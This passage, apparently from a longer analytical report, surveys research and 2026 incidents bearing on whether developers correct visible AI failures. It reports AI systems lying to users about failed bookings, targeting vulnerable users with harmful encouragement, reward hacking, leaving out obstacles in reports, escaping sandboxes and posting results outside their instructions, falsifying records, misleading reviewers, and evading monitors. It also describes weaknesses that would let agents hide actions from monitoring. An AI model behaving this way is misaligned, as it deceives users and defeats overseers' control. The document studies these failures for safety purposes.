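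People approved of more outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were correct hardly more often than before. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they had not become lazier.

Later work has considerably weakened these results, which had looked like strong support for the quiet failure stories. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the study and noticed that the trained model almost always gave the same letter as its answer. They traced this to the training code, which cut texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 482. In more than 85% of cases, the remaining text did not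 contain enough information to answer the question. The scoring model saw none of the text. A model trained this way can't learn to be right more often, so it can raise its score only by arguing better.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading task with the general scoring model, giving both models the full text. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

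The cuts alone may not explain the original result. When the critics put the cuts back and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. The critics also did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, where the code had cut short about a third of the problems.

People did accept more wrong answers from these models, but the study is now poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, because human raters often can't check long documents either. That is a reasonable defence of cutting the text for the scoring model, but not for the model that had to answer. In Christiano's stories, the AI has more information than the people judging it, whereas the model in this study often had too little to answer honestly.

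### Manipulating the users who respond to it

Micah Carroll, one of these critics, had already helped lead a study in which the scores came from users instead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

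In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and gave the model good ratings if it encouraged it. Before this training the model had almost always given sensible advice, but within a few rounds it began encouraging such urges.

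The researchers then made only 2% of users in the drug conversations and similar ones respond well to encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, but the tests did not contain the kinds of users it had learned to target.

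In one of the two corrections they tried, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the correction had worked.

They also had another model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. A user who was lied to will find out at the airport, but one who was persuaded to stay home may never suspect anything.

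This result fits Cotra's prediction, though the model did not have to be as sophisticated as Alex or know about the filter. Users still gave bad ratings when they heard about errors. The filter removed one way of avoiding those ratings, so training strengthened another that the filter missed. Developers might do better to change what they reward, for instance by scoring the model on whether the user ends up with a ticket.

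The main limitation is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would behave, and they admit that some of this behaviour was unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 is some evidence for the general mechanism, but its flattery was widespread, which is quite different from manipulating one user in fifty.

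Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' ratings can encourage manipulation, but doubt that Wen and colleagues showed the same for paid raters. A chatbot can learn a lot about the user who will rate it, but it usually knows nothing about an individual paid rater. So it can't pick out the gullible raters, though it can exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

### Good behaviour that depends on the question

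In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on a failure that is easy to produce. A model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also begin to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because bad training on a narrow task leads to much broader misbehaviour.

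One proposed remedy dilutes the bad examples with good ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations, then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

They then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python code, which made the prompts look more like the bad examples. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest consisted of harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers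 were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried correcting the models afterwards, which is closer to what a developer does after discovering a failure. They trained the models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

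Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a similar pattern in November 2025. In their study, a model learned reward hacking on programming tasks and became misaligned more generally. Chat-based safety training improved its behaviour in chat, but problems remained when it worked as an agent. This matches the worry about chatbot corrections more closely, because the failures that remained after training on conversations appeared in work that users may not watch.

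The Anthropic researchers also found remedies that worked, including preventing the reward hacking and making the safety training more varied. A stranger one, called inoculation prompting, is telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed on these tasks. The model may still cheat, but a well-behaved assistant might do the same with permission, so the cheating is less likely to lead to other bad behaviour. Anthropic has since used this method in training its own products.

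Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting prevented misbehaviour on ordinary questions. However, the inoculating instruction could bring the misbehaviour back, and so could harmless instructions with a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers trained a model on its own outputs or included its reasoning, as Anthropic's training probably does. The remedies they tested often reduced misbehaviour even when the triggers were present, so they did more than hide it.

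The researchers planted these failures in small, artificial experiments, so the percentages don't measure how often released models behave this way. The models misbehaved whenever a question was similar enough to the bad training data, and they didn't need to be hiding anything to do so. Anyone who asked such a question could see the failure, but a developer who doesn't know about the poisonous fish recipes has no particular reason to ask about fishing trips.

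*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) gives one reason why good behaviour may not carry over to new tasks. The researchers trained models to imitate either a teacher that worked safely or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The researchers think this is partly because what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. For example, deleting a file may be right for one task but disastrous for another.

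*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence. Earlier studies had mostly found that training a model to be more helpful weakened its safety training. In this study, the researchers trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness, and the safety gains persisted. They suggest that safe and helpful behaviour may overlap more in agents' work than in chat, where safety usually means refusing a request. A lasting correction could still be too narrow, but developers may not have to repeat it after every update.

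### Ten failures chosen in advance

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest experimental evidence that correction works. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Wen also led the study of misled evaluators. The team chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and power-seeking, and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce each one.

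Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and compared the results with the others'. They could not train on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

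They measured success as the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score of 1 that a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.70 has closed a quarter of its gap. The agents worked on three to five tests for each failure. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, multiplying the *n* fractions and taking the *n*th root. A method that made no progress on one test therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

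For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on another test the agents had never seen. The researchers tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and those models improved too. In automated audits, where another AI tried to provoke each failure in conversations of up to five turns, the corrected models did better in almost every comparison.

When Chen and colleagues let the agents work on only a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This fits Cotra's side of the argument, because a developer who fixes one scandal often has only one example of the failure. But it also suggests a practical answer, which is to collect several quite different examples before training against any of them.

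A new test is useful here only if a model whose failure was merely hidden would probably fail it. To use invented numbers, suppose a model that has really lost a tendency passes with a probability of 0.95. If the new test closely resembles the old ones, a model that still misbehaves elsewhere might pass with a probability of 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2, so a pass is weak evidence that the tendency is gone. If the test is different enough to cut that 0.8 to 0.2, the ratio rises to 4.75. This is why the unseen test and the conversations matter more than the scores the agents were trying to raise.

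The corrections were far from complete. In tests of which parts of the system mattered, the full system closed only about 23 to 29% of the gap on sycophancy. The researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Most of the models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and were probably too weak to play Cotra's training game.

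Another experiment partly answers the objection about size. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 to correct, before that version had received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so the researchers rejected corrections that made such recognition more common. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the early version to 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This shows that the method can work on a large model, though only for the ten failures the audit measured.

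A monitor found that the agents doing the research also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as a success.

### Failures that nobody has described

Researchers knew about all ten failures and had built tests for them before the work began. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents would have nothing to work on if a failure were new, or had seemed too minor in earlier models to test. OpenAI was in roughly this position in April 2025, when none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. Automated researchers might have reduced sycophancy quickly if given tests for it, but they would not have looked for it on their own.

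This kind of research can greatly shorten the repair time *r*, but does little about the detection lag *d*. If developers can correct a newly discovered failure in two days instead of two months, they can find it later and still fix it by the same date. But the total delay stays long if nobody finds the failure for a year, and the benefit disappears if nobody can say what a correct answer would look like.

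*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this problem could affect alignment research itself. Developers may ask AI to judge whether the next model is safe, which involves many questions without a clear test. Even without trying to sabotage the work, the AI could make systematic errors in its reports that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this danger by choosing their tests in advance, which is only possible for failures that people can already measure.

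Anthropic tested in 2025 whether people could find a failure without knowing what it was. Its researchers planted a hidden objective in a model and asked four teams to investigate. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and training data as well as talk to it, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that defenders have an advantage because they can look inside the system. It also suggests that users and journalists, who lack that access, might miss a failure that the developer could find.

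The teams still had an easier task than a developer would, because someone had planted a problem for them to find. Planted failures may also be unusually easy to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the models from Wen and colleagues' study. The faults in that study's training make the comparison less certain, but it is still a reason not to assume that methods that detect planted failures will also detect accidental ones.

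Chen and colleagues propose two tools that might help. One would use the failures of earlier models to predict new ones in the next model, so that developers could write tests before training it. Researchers could check this method on past models by predicting each generation's failures using only what people knew at the time. The other would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, though somebody would first have to notice those transcripts.

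Researchers could test discovery and correction together by planting failures in a model, counting the ones that correctors miss, and checking whether the corrected ones still appear in other kinds of task. If good correctors left little behind without knowing what to look for, that would be much stronger evidence for premise 3 than another success at fixing known problems.

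## How companies and governments responded to visible failures

A correction that works in an experiment prevents failures only if someone who controls the model applies it. The objection to the quiet failure stories therefore depends on people being willing, as well as able, to correct failures. They also have to correct the cause of a visible failure, because the same cause may produce another failure that is harder to see.

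Companies and governments can respond to a failure at three levels. An instance fix stops one failure in one product, as when OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. A practice change alters how a developer trains, tests or supervises its models in general, as when OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy. A rule change binds every developer, including those that have had no scandal, as a law requiring sycophancy tests would.

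Most of the chatbot scandals led only to fixes for the specific problem. The agent failures of 2026 led to more than that, but a response that follows a failure may have another cause. The best evidence of the cause is usually the decision-makers' own explanation, though companies have reasons to describe their motives favourably.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI said it added sycophancy tests because of the flattering GPT-4o update. The effect of those tests is less clear. On If Anyone Builds It, their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after the update. OpenAI's scores on tests of emotional reliance and mental health conversations rose sharply that October. Measuring the problem seems to have helped, at least by the measures OpenAI chose.

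thezvi quotes one of the failures that made OpenAI pause access to its internal model for long tasks, which the company described in July 2026. The model had found a faster way to train a small language model, and its instructions were to post the result only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark asked for submissions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and then posted the result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

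Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better, added monitoring that could interrupt a session, and let users inspect long sessions more closely. It then replayed situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

thezvi praised the company for pausing and for publishing the details, but he thought the changes mostly caught the model's attempts without removing its motive for making them. He argued that developers who keep patching "the marginal issue" are sitting on a time bomb. OpenAI can reply that it doesn't have to remove the motive if its monitors catch every serious attempt. That is a fair reply for as long as the monitors are better at spotting such attempts than the models are at disguising them.

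A larger pause followed in August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that it stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later, it released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this was the most capable model it had broadly deployed and the first to reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking by the model.

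Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had also halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had entered real organisations' systems.

### The September pause

OpenAI's August measures did not keep its models contained. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both incidents may have prompted the pause.

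Reports also disagree about when the internet access happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but the Press Trust of India gives 20 September. OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September, so it reacted either within days or after about three weeks.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and OpenAI fixed the flaws in its defences. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Blocking access is a substantial change because it removes a route that several models had used and applies to every frontier model the company trains, though it doesn't change whether the models look for a way out.

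Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times reports that the groups had not verified the patches.

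### The model OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks during internal testing. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

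This decision contrasts with OpenAI's choice in April 2025 to release the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI promised afterwards to treat deception and similar problems as grounds for blocking a release, and 17 months later it did so. No public statement connects the two decisions, and the attack on Hugging Face in July is an equally plausible reason for the extra caution. Either way, staff found the failure before customers did, and the company acted on it.

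OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so the decision delayed an improved Astra by two to seven weeks.

The new model did not clearly solve the problem that had held back its predecessor. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 recognised when it was being tested, which makes a good score less reassuring. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

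OpenAI was comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still have improved on the shelved GPT-6.1. But OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 partly because the model reported poorly on its own work, and GPT-6.2 did worse on a closely related measure than GPT-6, which customers already had. The company was willing to delay a release over this kind of failure, but it later released a model that still had a version of it.

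### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor should independently assess the controls, and a board committee should make sure that the problems the auditor finds get fixed.

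The accord is a joint promise by six companies to change their practices. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise the companies, and doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test.

The accord mentions that models might hack or gain access to systems in unintended ways, as had happened repeatedly that summer, so the incidents probably influenced the text. They may not have been the main reason for signing, since calls for binding regulation were growing too. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts those calls with the president's preference for corporate "self-policing". If the companies and the White House hoped that voluntary controls would make legislation less likely, the incidents could have led to the accord while delaying a rule change.

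US officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date. These deadlines make the promises easier to check, but a company that misses one still faces no penalty.

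### The Federal Trade Commission and the law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can already sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. Its investigation of AI developers became public at the end of September, after the attack on Hugging Face. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it, though the attack may have widened it.

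In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* adds that investigators want to know whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable behaviour, including unauthorised actions during tests. A visible failure has therefore given the agency something specific to ask about, even if it did not prompt the original investigation.

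Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before the subpoenas, alleging breaches of consumer protection law. The News links that lawsuit to young users' safety and mental health. These cases apply law that already binds every company. If a court or a settlement established that a precaution is part of a company's duty to consumers, other developers would have good reason to adopt it too.

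In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made the clearest proposal for a legal response to the agent incidents when he suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in hacking tests harm somebody. He is also a vice chair of the federal AI task force that Trump announced on 4 October, which is considering whether existing liability law can hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The task force's report is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The administration has rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, so the federal response to the incidents has consisted of voluntary promises and new uses of existing law.

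In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that would let the government examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring described the order as "seemingly in reaction" to the models' hacking risks. If so, officials acted on what models might do without waiting for a public disaster.

The table shows how far each response went.

| Response | Level | Evidence about its cause | Position in early December 2026 |
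|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sycophancy tests, 2025 | Practice change | OpenAI gave the GPT-4o update as the reason | Scores on related tests rose in October 2025 |
| OpenAI's August pause | Temporary practice change | Followed a model's escape from its sandbox | Training resumed, and GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Temporary practice change | Came soon after Anthropic disclosed three intrusions | The company described a pause of several weeks |
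| OpenAI's September pause | Practice change | OpenAI cited a model's unintended internet access | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Instance fix before release | OpenAI cited the model's behaviour | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| White House accord | Joint promise of practice changes | Wording matches the summer's incidents | First deadline is 31 December |
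| FTC inquiry | Enforcement of existing rules | Began before OpenAI's disclosure in July | The agency has subpoenaed two companies |

### Do near misses make people complacent?

Gwern Branwen argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happens in one, so people who doubt the danger can take it as evidence that they were right. He compares this with the Cold War, when commanders came close to launching nuclear weapons several times. Some people find those episodes frightening, while others say there was never much to fear because no nuclear war followed. Anyone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a "real" warning shot, without specifying what would count, can reject every candidate.

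Gwern also thinks early warnings will look ridiculous. Adults laugh when a small child threatens to kill somebody because they know that nearly all children grow into decent adults. There is no such assurance about AI, but people still laughed at Bing Chat's threats, set them to music and turned them into memes. Microsoft's patches made the behaviour rarer without fixing anything fundamental, and the public got used to it. Investigators call a similar process in industry "normalization of deviance". Staff stop worrying about a fault because it causes no immediate harm, and after a serious accident the investigators find many warnings that nobody acted on.

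That list partly reflects where investigators look, because an engineer who notices a crack and replaces the part rarely appears in an accident report. We would need to know what share of all near misses people act on.

The 2026 incidents fit Gwern's account closely until the middle of July. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the misbehaviour before the attack on Hugging Face but let the testing continue. After agents broke into another company, OpenAI stopped training and moved resources to safety. By Gwern's definition, the break-in was no longer a warning shot, because somebody had suffered real harm. The sequence supports his claim that near misses breed complacency, but it also suggests that fairly little harm can end that complacency, at least for a while.

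Since August 2025, companies have stopped training and the government has issued subpoenas, so Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint from that month that people barely responded to earlier warning signs is out of date. In a poll that CBS News cites, 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control.

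Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about what companies can learn from failures has held up better. After fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers who understood every component could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. They changed their methods, and six of the seven Apollo craft later sent to land on the Moon did so. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares say, the developer of a misbehaving AI system retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without learning exactly what went wrong inside it.

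OpenAI's response to the September incident falls between the two. The company identified the configuration error that gave the model internet access, much as NASA identified the wiring in the Apollo fire, and it searched for similar weaknesses. But unlike the Apollo engineers, OpenAI also needs to find out why its models keep looking for openings, and blocking internet access does not explain that.

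### Having a response ready

Contributors to AI safety forums in 2025 and 2026 were more hopeful, arguing that visible failures make it easier for governments to act. Governments find it hard to justify expensive rules against a danger that nobody has seen. After a demonstrated failure, ministers no longer have to defend acting on a theory, and proposals that seemed extreme can become mainstream. But the opportunity is brief, and officials tend to adopt whatever proposal is already available. People who want a particular response therefore have to prepare it, and explain the danger to the public, before a failure happens.

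They also set out conditions that an event must meet. People have to notice it, be surprised by it and know that AI was responsible. It also has to turn them against dangerous development, which is difficult because companies can argue after a cyberattack that defenders need better AI, and could say the same about medicine after an artificial pandemic.

Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree that preparation matters. They cite the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. Their example of a shock without a useful response is COVID-19. Governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic. The two cases suggest that a shock gives power to people who already have a plan, whether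 or not the plan addresses the cause.

The US response in autumn 2026 supports this. The incidents changed policy, but mostly through measures that institutions already knew how to use. The White House and the companies could agree quickly on external audits because these are familiar from banking and other regulated industries. The FTC could issue subpoenas because it already had the power to do so. Neither response required a new theory of AI risk, and neither limits how capable the next model can be.

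One way to avoid Gwern's circular definition is to decide in advance what will count as a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research organisation, has proposed five severity levels for loss of control over AI. According to IST's *Q&A* (2026), the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 depends mainly on whether people can still reverse the situation. Level 4 may also involve active concealment, real harm, and a system that works against its safety mechanisms.

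The Hugging Face attack shows how hard such a scale is to apply. People stopped the agents and repaired the damage, which suggests Level 3 at most. But the attack harmed another company, and some agents falsified records of what they had done, both signs of Level 4. Policymakers who adopted the scale would still have to decide, preferably in advance, which criterion takes priority.

### What a pause is worth as evidence

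Unlike withdrawing a chatbot update, pausing training leaves expensive computers and staff with less to do and may let a rival catch up. A pause is therefore better evidence that developers will correct failures when doing so harms their business, as premise 3 of the objection requires.

Resuming training can weaken that evidence. The whole episode favours the objection if the developer has first removed the cause of the failure. If the developer has only tightened the restrictions on the model and its tendency remains, the episode resembles the successive repairs in Christiano's 2021 story.

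The reader in the Bayes example gave the quiet failure story a probability of 17% after considering the chatbot record. Suppose she thinks a costly pause had a probability of 0.3 if the story is true and 0.6 if it is false (these figures are also invented). The likelihood ratio is 0.5, and her probability falls to about 9%. She then learns that the company resumed without knowing why its models try to escape. She gives that a probability of 0.8 if the story is true and 0.5 if it is false, so the ratio is 1.6 and her probability rises to about 14%. The whole episode still supports the objection, but much less than the pause alone does.

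Judging the September pause by these numbers alone gives it somewhat too little credit, because OpenAI had a tested remedy for part of the problem. Models without internet access can do much less harm outside the company. The remedy will be harder to keep once the same models work for customers, since many of the tasks people want agents to do require the internet.

### How competition changes the decision

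Suppose an incident would cause harm *H*, and a pause would lower its probability by *p*. The developer would bear a share *s* of the harm, through lawsuits or lost customers. Each week of waiting costs it *c*, and the pause lasts *w* weeks. A developer that considers only its own finances will pause if

*s* × *p* × *H* > *w* × *c*

If a one-week pause lowers the probability of a $1 billion harm by 10 percentage points, it prevents an expected $100 million of harm. A developer that would bear a fifth of that harm saves $20 million by pausing, so it will not pause if the delay costs $50 million. If its rivals paused too, the delay might cost only $10 million, and pausing would save more than it cost. The same would be true of a $50 million delay if stricter liability made the developer bear three fifths of the harm, because pausing would then save it $60 million.

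Ferguson's liability proposal would raise *s*, and a rule that made every developer wait would lower *c*. The accord does neither directly, because none of its four layers commits a company to pause. Its auditors could raise *s* indirectly if customers or investors punished a bad report. Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors. That is a reasonable concern for a competition regulator, but it makes it harder to agree on a rule that delays every developer equally.

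Competition can also encourage correction. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts wants the agent to stay within its authority and report honestly. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 inadequate on these two points, so shelving the model may have made commercial sense. This supports premise 2 of the objection, at least for failures that customers notice and dislike.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both said it would make sense to pace development after the summer's incidents. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and days before Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. OpenAI advertised the model as better than Anthropic's most powerful one on a test of professional work, and available at a fraction of the cost. The timing may be a coincidence, and OpenAI had spent about seven weeks on the new version since shelving the old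 one. But each further week of testing would have been expensive, and OpenAI had no assurance that Anthropic would wait too.
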